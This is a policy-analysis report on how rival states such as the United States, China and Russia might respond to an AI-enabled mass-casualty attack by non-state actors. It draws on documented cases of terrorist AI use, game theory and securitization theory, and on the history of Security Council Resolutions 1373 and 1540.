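# How states would likely respond to an AI-enabled mass-casualty attack by non-state actors

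## What attack is meant and what states could do in response

In an AI-enabled mass-casualty attack by a non-state actor, a private group or individual kills a large number of people with help from an artificial intelligence system. Particular concerns are the release of a disease agent or toxin and the sabotage of computer systems that keep people alive. Such an attack would probably draw a response from many countries at once, including some that distrust each other, such as the United States, China and Russia. It might push them to work together against the attackers, or give them new grounds to accuse, restrict or fight one another. Any forecast of which is likelier depends on what counts as such an attack and what counts as a response.

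### The attack

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) defines a non-state actor as a person or group that does not act under the lawful authority of any state. This includes terrorist organisations, cults, criminal gangs and lone individuals, but not foreign intelligence services. The distinction is less clear when a government pays, arms or hosts a group, and much of the politics after an attack would depend on whether a government had done so.

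There is no agreed number of deaths above which an attack counts as "mass-casualty". A minimum somewhere in the hundreds seems reasonable for a question about relations between states, because other governments can hardly treat an attack that deadly as one country's police matter.

An attack counts as AI-enabled here only if the AI's help mattered to its success or scale. Asking a chatbot for driving directions would not qualify. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the American company Anthropic on abuse of its AI model Claude, uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm someone does with AI than without it. Uplift matters because, as Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, lack of capability has historically held back mass-casualty attacks more than lack of motive has. But uplift is hard to establish after an attack. Two governments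 could read the same chat records and disagree about whether the attackers would have succeeded without AI, and a government that dislikes AI regulation would have a reason to conclude that they would have.

How the harm crosses borders depends on the weapon. A contagious disease puts every country at risk wherever the attackers release it, which gives rivals a shared interest in stopping it but also a reason to close borders and hoard medicines. An agent that does not pass from person to person, such as anthrax or a toxin, harms mainly the people exposed to the release, so other countries have more to fear from a repeat than from the attack itself. A cyber attack on hospitals, power or water kills indirectly, when treatment, heating or clean water fails, so the death toll may be disputed. The deaths may all occur in one country, but malicious code can spread past its target, and attackers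 often work through computers in several other countries, whose police then hold part of the evidence.

### What has happened so far

No publicly known biological or cyber attack meets all of these conditions. In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues), which still treats the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terror attack as a future event and makes nine predictions about how it may occur.

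Smaller attacks involving AI have already happened. Tech Against Terrorism, the London-based non-profit that published *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), keeps a tally of publicly reported cases in which terrorists, violent extremists or other mass attackers used an AI tool for practical help. By July 2026 it had counted more than 30 cases, which it linked to more than 70 deaths. That averages just over two deaths per case, but the tally isn't broken down by event, so one attack could account for most of the deaths. A link between a chatbot and a killing also doesn't show that the chatbot's help made a difference.

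The fullest evidence of an organised armed group using AI comes from Nigeria. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, published a study of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement whose two main factions fight in the country's northeast. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 interviews with 27 former members and found both factions using AI for weapons support, tactical planning, operational security and reviews of past missions. In an interview with the news agency AFP, published in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich said the militants had "dedicated units" for AI and organised training in how to use it.

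All these uses served ordinary guerrilla war. One former commander described using AI to learn how to jump trenches on motorcycles. The Decoder quotes Juelich's judgement that the group's use of AI "remains conventional", along with her warning that some former members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons. The evidence is a little old for a fast-moving technology. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that most of the use dates from 2024 and that AI companies told *The New York Times* in July 2026 that their safeguards had improved a good deal since then.

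The interviews cover only 27 former members of one movement, and outsiders cannot easily check their recollections. But Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, said in France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that the interviews fitted what his own research had begun to uncover. According to the same article, the militants used the American chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, so an attack by such a group could embarrass the United States, China or both.

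Juelich's findings differ less from some earlier assessments than they seem to, since a group can use AI heavily for routine tasks and still be far from having a biological weapon. In December 2025 Marcus Fowler, a former CIA agent who now runs a cybersecurity firm, told Fortune (2025) that militant groups still saw the more sophisticated uses of AI as "aspirational". CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from July 2026, predicts that the effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

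Anthropic has described cases involving its own users, which it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The case closest to an armed group involved a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of human software engineers while trying to develop guided rockets and missiles. The cell test-fired one rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic has no evidence that it fielded a working weapon. Five other cases involved biological research that could support weapons development. All five involved working scientists, several with state support or ties to state or military institutions. Anthropic does not name their countries, does not assert that they meant harm, and does not take the cases as a sign of an imminent threat. The biological cases are more relevant to what governments may suspect of each other than to terrorism.

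The cyber cases are more mixed, with suspected state spies, criminals and politically motivated individuals all using similar methods. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment for it, broke into an energy company for money and then claimed that they could control the car chargers in customers' homes. For a separate analysis, Anthropic drew on 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026.

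The documented cases are a minimum, because a company can report only what it sees on its own service. It sees nothing when someone runs an open-weight model, which is an AI model whose developer has published its parameters (the numbers that training produces), so anyone can run and alter it without the developer. Tech Against Terrorism points out that a group can strip out such a model's safety features and run it offline, and that nobody can recall the model once it is in circulation.

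### Five forms of response

States can respond to an attack in five ways. In each, rivals may unite by acting together, or their rivalry may harden. Hardening ranges from each side acting on its own to open hostility.

| Form of response | Rivals unite | Rivalries harden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Condemn the attack | They back one statement against the attackers | Each issues its own, and some blame a rival government or its AI companies |
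| Make binding rules | They vote for the same obligations and carry them out at home | A veto stops the rules, or each bloc writes its own |
| Share intelligence and police work | Their services exchange names, samples and computer records, and hand over suspects | Services hold back what they know, or accuse the other side of sheltering the attackers |
| Control materials and tools | They license and screen the same laboratory supplies and AI models | Each cuts the other off from its own supplies, computer chips or models |
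| Use force | They fight the group together, or let one another do so | One strikes a state that it holds responsible, and others help that state |

A government gives up almost nothing by condemning an attack, so a joint statement is weak evidence that anything else will follow. The other four forms of response require governments to spend money, reveal secrets or accept limits on their freedom of action, and they depend on institutions that vary a good deal in strength.

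The UN Security Council is the most powerful of these on paper. Ten of its 15 members serve two-year terms, and five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent. A resolution needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it on a matter of substance. Most of what the Council issues only urges states to act. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, however, it can declare a threat to international peace and then order sanctions, impose duties on governments or authorise force. Such a decision, called a Chapter VII resolution here, binds all UN member states, including those that had no vote on it. This is the quickest way to make law for the whole world, but it is still up to each government to carry it out.

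Biological weapons also have their own treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members, who include nearly every state, promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Each must also outlaw these activities on its own territory, which is how the treaty reaches private groups. Unlike the treaty on chemical weapons, the Convention has no inspectors or any other means of checking compliance. Talks on a verification system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the suspect or its ally may hold a veto.

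States' responses depend a good deal on attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack and whether a state helped or sheltered them. The question of state involvement is usually more likely to cause conflict. If investigators can show that a group acted alone, rival states can condemn and pursue it with little harm to each other. Otherwise, each government may suspect the state it already distrusts. Attempts to set up a permanent international body for attribution have failed, so national intelligence services do most of it, and rivals have little reason to trust their findings.

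AI seems to make attribution harder in some ways and easier in others. Investigators of cyber attacks used to treat great technical skill as a hint that a government was involved, but Anthropic reports that this is no longer reliable because AI lets individuals mount operations that once took a skilled team. However, an AI company's records may reveal a plot that no intelligence service has noticed, although a rival government might well doubt records from a foreign private firm. If the attackers run an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer has no records of how they used it.

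Controls on materials and tools could lead to hardening without anyone choosing it. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) predicts that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack would make heavy-handed American regulation more likely, including export controls and limits on the distribution of models, and that China would gain from the damage to American developers. This is one writer's guess, in a piece that urges AI companies to act before the government does, but the mechanism is plausible. An export control aimed at terrorists also determines which foreign countries may buy a product, and legislators who already see AI as a contest with China would probably write it with both terrorists and China in mind.

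Uniting and hardening can also happen at the same meeting. In August 2026 the Security Council discussed Da'esh, also known as Islamic State, whose West African branch is one of the two factions in Juelich's study. The meeting record, United Nations' *Strong International Cooperation, Concrete Action Key to Defeat Da’esh’s Expansive, Adaptive Network*, shows speaker after speaker calling for joint action and no member defending the group. Yet the American representative listed drug cartels and "violent left-wing extremists" alongside Islamic terrorists as her country's priority threats. Russia's representative complained of double standards and of the lack of cooperation after the 2022 explosions on the Nord Stream gas pipelines. Pakistan's representative said that no state could confront terrorism alone, but also that a neighbouring state was actively supporting attacks on his country. The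 members agreed that the group was an enemy but disagreed about who was helping it and whose acts should count as terrorism.

Describing the response only as "unite" or "divide" would therefore leave out a lot. States might jointly condemn the attack within hours and still have separate export rules and no shared investigation a year later.

### Why the evidence is indirect

No attack of this kind has happened, so nobody can observe how states respond to one. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) warn against estimating catastrophic harm from AI by inferring future risks only from past experience, which they call the Lucretius problem. They propose that analysts systematically invent catastrophic scenarios alongside their quantitative work. Forecasts of how governments will behave face the same problem, and are harder still because governments also learn from the past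 and may refuse to repeat it.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the question, and each has a different weakness. Theories of international relations conflict on when a common enemy should bring rivals together. The years after the attacks of 11 September 2001 provide the richest record and cover all five forms of response, but the United States then had no equal and was on better terms with Russia and China. Earlier biological and cyber incidents involved weapons closer to those in question, but most killed few people or had a state behind them. Surveys, expert forecasts and tabletop exercises, in which officials or experts talk through an invented crisis, deal directly with imagined attacks, but participants in an exercise do not have to live with the results of their decisions. The most recent evidence is what governments have said and signed about AI in terrorists' hands, but no such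 attack has yet tested their promises.

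## What theory predicts when rival states face a common terrorist enemy

The most familiar prediction is that a shared enemy turns rivals into partners, which economists call the common-enemy effect. De Jaegher (2021), in *Common-Enemy Effects*, traces the idea through several disciplines and distinguishes four lines of research. In one, a common threat makes each party's effort matter more, so each loses more by slacking. Another consists of experiments on how group members behave when they face an opposing group. The other two are models of coalitions against a single opponent and models of the rule that the enemy of my enemy is my friend.

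Much of the evidence is about people rather than governments. According to *My Enemy's Enemy, My Friend*, an article from SPSP, an American society of social psychologists, many studies over some 60 years have found that even hostile groups begin to like each other when they face a common enemy. The article also describes how, at the 1985 Geneva summit, Ronald Reagan asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether the Soviet Union would help the United States if aliens attacked it, and a puzzled Gorbachev agreed that it would. But aliens would have had no ties to either superpower, whereas terrorists have home countries, get money and shelter from someone, and usually hate some governments more than others. The argument therefore applies to terrorists only if at least three conditions are met.

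For rival states to cooperate against a terrorist group, both governments have to feel threatened. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, points out that governments see their risks differently, since terrorist groups direct most of their hatred at a few countries, above all the United States, Israel and the United Kingdom. A contagious disease would largely meet this condition because it could spread to both countries, but a toxin released in one city might not.

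Cooperation depends on neither government suspecting the other of having helped the attackers, and on neither gaining much from the other's loss. Rivals are less likely than other states to meet the second condition, because a government that wants its competitor weaker may be slow to help even if it is sincerely horrified by the attack. Commercial interests can also discourage cooperation. In Sandler's example, a country with lucrative contracts in a state that sponsors terrorism will not support hostile action against that state.

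Stein's *Conflict and Cohesion* (1976) reviewed tests of the claim that conflict with outsiders makes a group more cohesive and concluded that it is "not uniformly true", because other variables intervene. Even where the claim holds, the cohesion may come mostly from hostility to outsiders. PoliSciData's *External Threat Increases National Identity, But Mostly by Fueling Outgroup Hostility* reports this result from American experiments by Nicholas Sambanis and Amber Hye-Yon Lee. If an attack unites Americans mainly by making them angrier at foreigners, it could make cooperation with China harder, even if China had nothing to do with the attack.

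### Why states guard themselves and leave the attack to others

Governments that meet all three conditions may still fail to cooperate, because each can benefit from the others' work. *Counterterrorism* (Arce and Sandler 2005) analyses this as a choice between two kinds of policy. Proactive measures go after the group, including its members, money and camps. They make every potential target safer, even countries that contributed nothing. Defensive measures, such as border checks and guards, mainly protect the country that pays for them and may send the terrorists elsewhere.

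Sandler gives a simple numerical example with two countries. Each country gains 4 from an attack on the group, but the country that carries it out also loses 6. When one country guards itself, it gains 6 and both countries lose 4. The guarding country's loss comes from its spending and the greater danger to its citizens abroad, while the other country's loss comes from the attacks diverted to it. The table combines the two choices, with country X's result first in each cell.

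| | Y attacks the group | Y does nothing | Y guards itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X attacks the group | 2, 2 | −2, 4 | −6, 6 |
| X does nothing | 4, −2 | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| X guards itself | 6, −6 | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

X and Y each do best by guarding themselves, whatever the other does. Both therefore end up at −2, although each would have had 2 if both had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off than they could have been. Sandler and Siqueira (2008), in *Games and Terrorism*, note that mutual defence gives the lowest combined total of all nine outcomes. The exact numbers don't matter much. In general, an attack on the group adds B to each country's payoff and takes c from the attacking country's. Guarding adds b to the guarding country's payoff and takes C from each country's. The result holds whenever c lies between B and 2B, and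 b between C and 2C.

There is good evidence that defence diverts attacks. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) show in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* that aircraft hijackings fell steeply after American and other airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, while other kinds of hostage-taking rose. When the United States fortified its embassies, terrorists attacked fewer embassies and more diplomats outside them. In both cases the shift was between targets or methods, which does not establish that terrorists will move to another country. A group with a grievance against one government may not want to.

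The prediction changes when terrorists single out one country. Arce and Sandler find that such a country may stop relying on defence and attack the group itself, which lets other countries benefit without contributing. In the numbers above, X does better by attacking than by guarding once the attack is worth more than 8 to X, instead of 4. This would fit a world in which the victim of an AI-enabled attack fights and its rivals offer sympathy but don't join in. Countries that help may also be attacked. Britain let American bombers use its airbases for the 1986 raid on Libya. According to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, terrorist attacks on American and British interests jumped for about three months after the raid.

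Kattelman (2013), in *The Dilemma of Liberal Democracies*, tested the theory against the actions of 138 states in 2002, the year after the 11 September attacks. About 55% took some costly action, and about 27% took only defensive action. Kattelman concludes that most states choose defence and leave the fighting to a few powerful ones. But the figures imply that nearly 29% did more than defend, slightly more than the share that only defended. This is partly because Kattelman counts a country as attacking even if it only hosted foreign troops for the campaign in Afghanistan or similar operations. Wealth and NATO membership predicted what a country did, but the number of attacks or casualties it had suffered did not. The basic game leaves out the obligations that come with an alliance such as NATO.

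The basic game also leaves out rivalry. X ignores what happens to Y but doesn't welcome Y's losses. If X welcomed them, it would have even less reason to destroy a group that threatened both states. A government can also do worse than nothing by offering the terrorists refuge on condition that they attack somewhere else.

Other changes to the game make cooperation easier. If an attack on the group works only when both countries join in, joint action can become stable, though so can mutual defence. Countries that expect to deal with each other indefinitely can also reward help and punish failure to help. Sandler doubts that this helps governments much, arguing that they look no further than the next election, whereas terrorist groups take a long view and cooperate rather well. That seems too simple, because Kattelman cites research showing that democracies tend to honour alliance commitments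 despite changes of leader, and China's leaders face no competitive elections.

Sandler, a leading proponent of the free-riding theory, wrote that governments would not build networks to match those of the terrorists unless terrorists used weapons of mass destruction. A biological attack that killed many people would be such a use, so he does not claim that the theory would hold after one.

### The weakest link

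In the game above, each country's attack on the group adds to the common safety, but some kinds of protection don't add up this way. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described "weakest-link" goods, whose total supply equals the smallest contribution anyone makes, and "best-shot" goods, whose supply equals the largest. A vaccine is roughly a best-shot good, since one successful laboratory can serve the world if its government lets it. Controls on dangerous materials are closer to weakest-link goods.

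Suppose three countries control the sale of a laboratory supply, and the controls stop 90% of illicit buyers in two of the countries and 20% in the third. A group that can buy anywhere will go to the third country, so the joint protection of all three is 20%. It would equal the average of the three rates, 67%, only if the group chose its supplier at random. Raising one of the strict countries' rates to 100% would not change the joint protection, but raising the third country's rate to 50% would increase it to 50%.

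The 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie illustrates the problem. Sandler and Siqueira recount that the bomb was in luggage transferred from a Malta flight, and airlines did not rescreen luggage from connecting flights. Open-weight models could create a similar problem. If one country lets a developer publish a dangerous model, users everywhere can copy it, whatever other governments require of their own companies. Sandler (2005), in *Collective versus unilateral responses to terrorism*, considers cooperation especially hard when many countries must take part and outsiders can undo their work, such as in freezing terrorists' assets.

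*Cooperation and the common enemy effect* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2012) offers a more hopeful prediction. It compares defence against nature, where players' efforts add up, with defence against an enemy who strikes the least defended player. Against nature, each player is tempted to let the others do the work. That temptation disappears against the enemy, because a player who slacks becomes the target. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which each player is willing to do its part if it expects the others to do theirs. Rivals could then cooperate without liking each other, but they would need to believe each other, which is often the difficulty. Mutual neglect is also a stable outcome.

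This result depends on the enemy knowing where the gaps are. A later article, *Collective action and the common enemy effect* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2016), finds that an intelligent attacker makes a difference only if the defenders move first and visibly, and the attacker cannot commit to striking at random. Even then, the effect varies with the details of the game. Sandler and Siqueira also review several models in which a government does best to leave some targets undefended, because little would be lost if they were attacked. This reasoning is harder to apply to a disease agent or a published AI model, because the harm spreads beyond the place where controls were weak.

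Countries with strict controls can respond to a weak link by paying for better controls there, ending sales to the lax country, or trying to coerce it. If the weak link is a rival's laboratory or AI company, the strict country may see cutting it off as the obvious response, while the rival may see that as economic warfare.

### How suspicion changes the choice

None of these games deals with the possibility that the other government helped the attackers. This possibility matters when the attacked state is deciding whether to share its evidence with a rival. If the rival is innocent, sharing brings a gain of g, perhaps because the rival can find the remaining attackers. If the rival was complicit, sharing brings a loss of l, because an accomplice now knows the evidence and its sources. Refusing to share brings no gain or loss.

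Suppose the attacked state gains g by cooperating with an innocent rival and loses l by cooperating with a complicit one. If p is the probability that the rival was complicit, the expected value of cooperation is (1 − p)g − pl, which is positive only when p is below g/(g + l). With g = 3 and l = 9, the threshold is 3/12, or 25%, so the attacked state needs to be more than 75% sure of its rival's innocence for cooperation to be worthwhile.

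If the state starts with p at 10%, cooperation is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, so it cooperates. Investigators then discover that one of the attackers used to work in a laboratory run by the rival's army. He may have acted on his own, but suppose that such a link is four times as likely to turn up if the rival was complicit as if it was innocent. The odds of complicity rise from 1:9 to 4:9, so p is now about 31% and cooperation is worth about −0.7. The state refuses, although it still thinks its rival is more than twice as likely to be innocent as guilty. Ambiguous evidence can also divide allies, because an ally that trusted the rival a little more, and had started at 5%, would reach only about 17% on the same evidence and keep cooperating.

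The threshold also depends on the kind of cooperation. A joint condemnation gives away little even if the rival turns out to be guilty, so the loss l is small. If l is 1 instead of 9, the threshold rises to 75%. During an epidemic, the gain g might be much larger because the rival may hold samples or medicines that the attacked state needs. If g and l are both 9, the threshold is 50%.

The calculation's main weakness is that it treats the rival as passive. An innocent government can lower p by opening its records or handing over a suspect, and a guilty one can pretend to do the same. If the attacked state refuses to cooperate, the rival may also take the refusal as an accusation and respond with the hostility that the attacked state feared. Leaders rarely judge such evidence neutrally, and one who already wants a confrontation has reason to find the link to the army laboratory convincing.

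### Whose survival is at stake

The theories so far assume that governments know what threatens them, whereas securitization theory explains how something comes to count as a threat. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave its standard statement in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone with the standing to speak for a community, usually a political leader, declares that a danger threatens the survival of something the community values. An audience, such as a parliament, the public or allied governments, then accepts or rejects the claim. A rejected claim is only an attempt at securitization, but if the audience accepts it, leaders can take exceptional measures that would not get through ordinary politics, such as emergency laws, secret surveillance or a sudden ban on a technology.

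Leaders can use the same attack to support different claims about who poses the threat. If the attackers had used a Chinese open-weight model, an American president could say that terrorists with AI threaten every country, or that Chinese AI threatens America. Beijing could reply that American hostility is the real danger. Each claim would justify different measures, and the number of deaths would not determine which one prevailed.

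Critics can fairly object that the theory is better at describing events than predicting them. It is often hard to tell which audience mattered or when it accepted the claim, and analysts may be tempted to infer acceptance from the measures that followed. The theory may also overstate the effect of speech. Governments would probably adopt emergency measures after a sufficiently deadly epidemic, however their leaders described it.

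In 2009 Buzan and Wæver extended the idea to macrosecuritization, in which many states accept one overriding threat and treat their own disputes as part of it, with the Cold War as the model case. Buzan (2006), in *Will the 'global war on terrorism' be the new Cold War?*, had asked whether the American-led war on terrorism could organise world politics as the Cold War had. Two decades later, it has not done so, and Buzan (2024), in *A new cold war?*, argues that the world is already in a Second Cold War.

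Accepting a common threat may also mean less than it seems to, because a government can join a global struggle against terrorism partly because the label is useful against its opponents at home. *Chinese Macrosecuritization* examines how China has aligned itself with worldwide security discourses and how doing so has affected its domestic politics and foreign relations.

In his doctoral dissertation, the international relations scholar Nathan Sears tried to explain why great powers so often fail to treat shared dangers as shared. He argues in the abstract, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, that no world authority can speak or act for humanity's security, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. Within each power, he argues, the view that humanity must survive a common threat competes with the view that the nation must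 survive its rivals. When the national view wins, the great powers fear each other more than the danger itself.

Sears names three things that decide which account wins: how stable the distribution of power is, how strong the domestic groups promoting each account are, and what leaders believe about the threat. He applied these to the 1940s attempt to put atomic energy under international control, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. By his reasoning, an AI-enabled attack would come at a bad time, because power is shifting between the United States and China and many people in both countries already describe AI as a race between them. Sears had earlier warned in *Existential Security* (2020) that treating such dangers as matters of national security could make them worse.

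His theory is about threats to human survival, and an attack that killed several hundred or even many thousands of people would not be one. Such an attack might be too small to override rivalry, but it might also be easier to deal with, because great powers can act against a terrorist group without giving up their own weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention is also an awkward case. The superpowers agreed to it in the middle of the Cold War, but without inspectors, so whether it counts as a failure depends on how much one expects of a treaty.

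Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, agree that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded, but they call the existing explanations ad hoc and offer one based on how people think about time. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, partly attributes the nuclear powers' refusal to disarm to their attachment to established routines. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, worry that security policy in humanity's name might extend the reach of the already powerful. A government on the weaker side of a rivalry could easily see a worldwide AI control regime that way.

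### What each theory predicts

The table shows what each theory predicts for the five forms of response. The common-enemy column assumes its three conditions hold. The suspicion column assumes there is some evidence, but not proof, that a rival state was involved. The last column assumes the present rivalry between the great powers continues.

| Form of response | Common enemy | Free riding and weakest links | Suspicion of complicity | Sears's theory |
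| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Condemn the attack | One joint statement | One joint statement, because it costs little | Usually still a joint statement | A joint statement at most, with each side adding its own enemies |
| Make binding rules | The same duties for all, which states then carry out | Wide agreement, but uneven compliance | A veto if the rules would expose or punish the suspected state | Vague common rules and stricter rival ones |
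| Share intelligence and police work | Regular exchange that outlasts the crisis | Selective exchange, which each state uses mainly to protect itself | Sharing stops early, because a mistake is so costly | Exchange within each bloc, little between them |
| Control materials and tools | Common licensing, with help for weak countries | Strict controls at home and too little help for the weakest | Controls aimed at the suspected state | Controls on chips and models that mainly serve the rivalry |
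| Use force | A joint campaign, or consent to one | The main victim fights while others hold back | Threats or strikes against the suspected state | Each side resists the other's use of force |

All four theories allow for joint condemnation, so a unanimous vote in the days after an attack would do little to distinguish them. Intelligence sharing and controls on materials are better tests, especially after a year or two. If free riding is the main obstacle, even rivals that believe each other innocent of the attack should spend too little on controls in weak countries. If suspicion is the main obstacle, rivals should cooperate well after attacks by groups with no state ties, but cooperation should break down when evidence of such ties appears. Sears's theory implies that relations between the great powers before the attack matter more than free riding or suspicion, so the response to similar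 attacks would be united in a calm decade but divided in a tense one.

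## The binding rules the Security Council made after 2001

In the three years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council twice ordered every country to change its laws. It adopted Resolution 1373, on terrorism in general, 17 days after the attacks. Resolution 1540, on keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors, followed in April 2004 after months of bargaining. Both passed unanimously, with American, Russian and Chinese votes, and both remain in force. They are the best evidence that rival powers can agree on binding rules about terrorism, and the later history of Resolution 1540 gives a fair idea of how effective such rules are once the shock of an attack has faded.

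### What the Council ordered in September 2001

The Security Council adopted *Resolution 1373* under Chapter VII of the UN Charter on 28 September 2001. The paragraphs that begin with "decides" bind every state, while those that begin with "calls upon" are only recommendations.

Under the binding paragraphs, every state must make it a crime to fund terrorism and must freeze the assets of people who commit or attempt terrorist acts. It must not support anyone involved in such acts, actively or passively, or give them safe haven. It must also bring terrorists to justice, stop them at its borders, warn other states of coming attacks and help those states with criminal investigations as far as it can. The Council only called on states to exchange more operational information, such as details of terrorists' movements and forged papers, and to join the existing treaties against terrorism. Even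 within three weeks of the September 11 attacks, governments seem to have been more willing to accept binding rules on banks and courts than on their intelligence services.

The Council also set up a committee of all 15 members to monitor the resolution. It called on all states to report within 90 days on what they had done, according to the United Nations press release *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). In the preamble, the Council reaffirmed the right of self-defence, which it had recognised in Resolution 1368 on 12 September.

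The Council had not made general law of this kind before. *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst 2004), a legal briefing for the London institute Chatham House, explains that the Council had otherwise used Chapter VII against particular situations or conduct. The courts it set up to try war crimes, for example, covered only Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. Resolution 1373 deals with a type of behaviour, wherever it occurs, and has no end date. States usually make such rules by treaty, which they can decline to join. They cannot opt out of a Chapter VII decision, which overrides their other international obligations, and lawyers dispute whether any court can review it.

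The speed caused problems. The resolution requires states to treat terrorist acts as serious crimes but doesn't define them, so each government could use its own definition. Its only reference to human rights standards concerns applications for refugee status. Critics, including successive UN special rapporteurs on human rights and counterterrorism, have argued that governments used this freedom to pass vague laws and use them against dissidents. Freezing someone's assets "without delay" also leaves little time for a hearing beforehand.

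Defenders of the resolution can reply that states had failed for decades to agree on a definition of terrorism, so waiting for one would have meant having no resolution. They can add that the Council never released anyone from human-rights law, and that the text includes the phrase "lawful means". The Council later partly addressed the criticism. Resolution 1456 (2003) told states that their counterterrorism measures must comply with human-rights law, and Resolution 1566 (2004) described the kind of acts the Council had in mind. But these took 16 months and three years to arrive, and by then many countries had already written their terrorism laws. After an AI-enabled attack the same dispute would probably return and be more intense, because governments would want to know who had been asking AI systems about weapons.

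### How the permanent members agreed on Resolution 1540

President George W. Bush told the UN General Assembly in 2003 that the United States would seek a resolution criminalising the spread of weapons of mass destruction by non-state actors. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will recounts in *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* that an American draft circulated among the five permanent members from December, and that they debated it for months before anyone else could join in.

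During those months the world learned how large the private trade in nuclear technology already was. A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who had led Pakistan's work on enriching uranium, had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of middlemen and companies. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, says the 2001 attacks and Khan's exposure were the shocks that produced the resolution. Khan's network became public after Bush's speech, so its exposure must have strengthened the proposal more than inspired it. The exposure also changed what the proposal had to cover, because Khan's suppliers were businessmen with no terrorist purpose.

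According to Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, the United States and Britain worked on early drafts together, then brought in China, France and Russia. Russia had its own informal draft. The five presented a text to the ten elected members only after agreeing on it among themselves. On 22 April 2004 the Council held an open meeting on the draft resolution, which is unusual, and more than 30 countries outside the Council commented. After a few changes, the Council voted on 28 April.

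Several concessions made the unanimous vote possible. Many states thought the surest way to keep such weapons from terrorists was for governments to destroy their own, and they got disarmament mentioned, but only in the preamble. Earlier drafts covered missiles and drones "intended" to deliver the weapons, while the final text covers only those "specially designed" to do so, which protects ordinary trade in drones and rockets. Another paragraph ensures that the resolution does not change states' rights and duties under the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

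The use of force was the most sensitive issue. Pakistan, then an elected member, feared that a Chapter VII resolution could be a pretext for attacking a state that failed to comply. A year earlier, the American and British governments had justified the invasion of Iraq by its supposed weapons of mass destruction. Britain replied that the draft did not authorise enforcement against anyone and that any such action would need a new Council decision. The United States also said that the resolution was "not about enforcement".

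India accepted that time was short, but objected to 15 governments writing rules for every state and then appointing themselves to check compliance. It asked, "who will monitor the monitors?" Some speakers wanted a treaty among all UN members instead, though others recognised that negotiating one could take years. Objections continued after the vote. At a Council debate in 2007, according to Reaching Critical Will, Indonesia was still uneasy about the Council acting as a legislature, and Cuba complained of "deliberately ambiguous provisions" that might license actions contrary to the UN Charter.

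Thomas Wuchte, who coordinated American policy on the resolution from 2006 to 2012, gives a different account of its early years in *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* (2024). He calls the absence of challenges to its legitimacy the most positive part of implementing it. The two accounts can both be true, since a government can resent how the Council made a rule and still file its reports. Wuchte also notes that supporters won over cautious states by promising that nobody would use the resolution to name and shame them. That promise helps explain why so many states went along with the resolution and why it has so little force.

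### What Resolution 1540 requires

Resolution 1540 (2004) imposes three main duties on states. They must not support non-state actors that try to develop, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from doing any of these things, or from helping or financing others who do. They must also control the weapons, their means of delivery and "related materials" on their territory by accounting for them, guarding them, policing borders and licensing exports.

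Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst point out that the definition of a non-state actor covers even an ordinary company that ships chemical weapons without government permission. The duty to control materials isn't limited to non-state actors, so a government has to secure its own laboratories as well as private ones.

The Council left a lot to each government's judgement. The resolution requires "appropriate" and "effective" laws and controls, but it sets no standard for either term and no penalty for states that don't comply. A committee of all the Council's members monitors implementation and works by consensus, so one member can block a decision. A group of up to nine experts helps the committee fill in a matrix for each country, a standard form that lists the resolution's separate obligations and the laws or other measures the country has for each.

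The committee also tries to match countries that need help with countries and organisations that offer it. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025), delivered in August, reported 33 requests from 24 states. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025) reported that 46 states and 20 organisations had offered assistance by November. More states have offered help than requested it, but the Stimson Center found that states have trouble obtaining it through the committee. Some offers may also be out of date, because only two states and one organisation updated theirs when the committee invited every UN member and 39 organisations to do so.

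### How far states have carried it out

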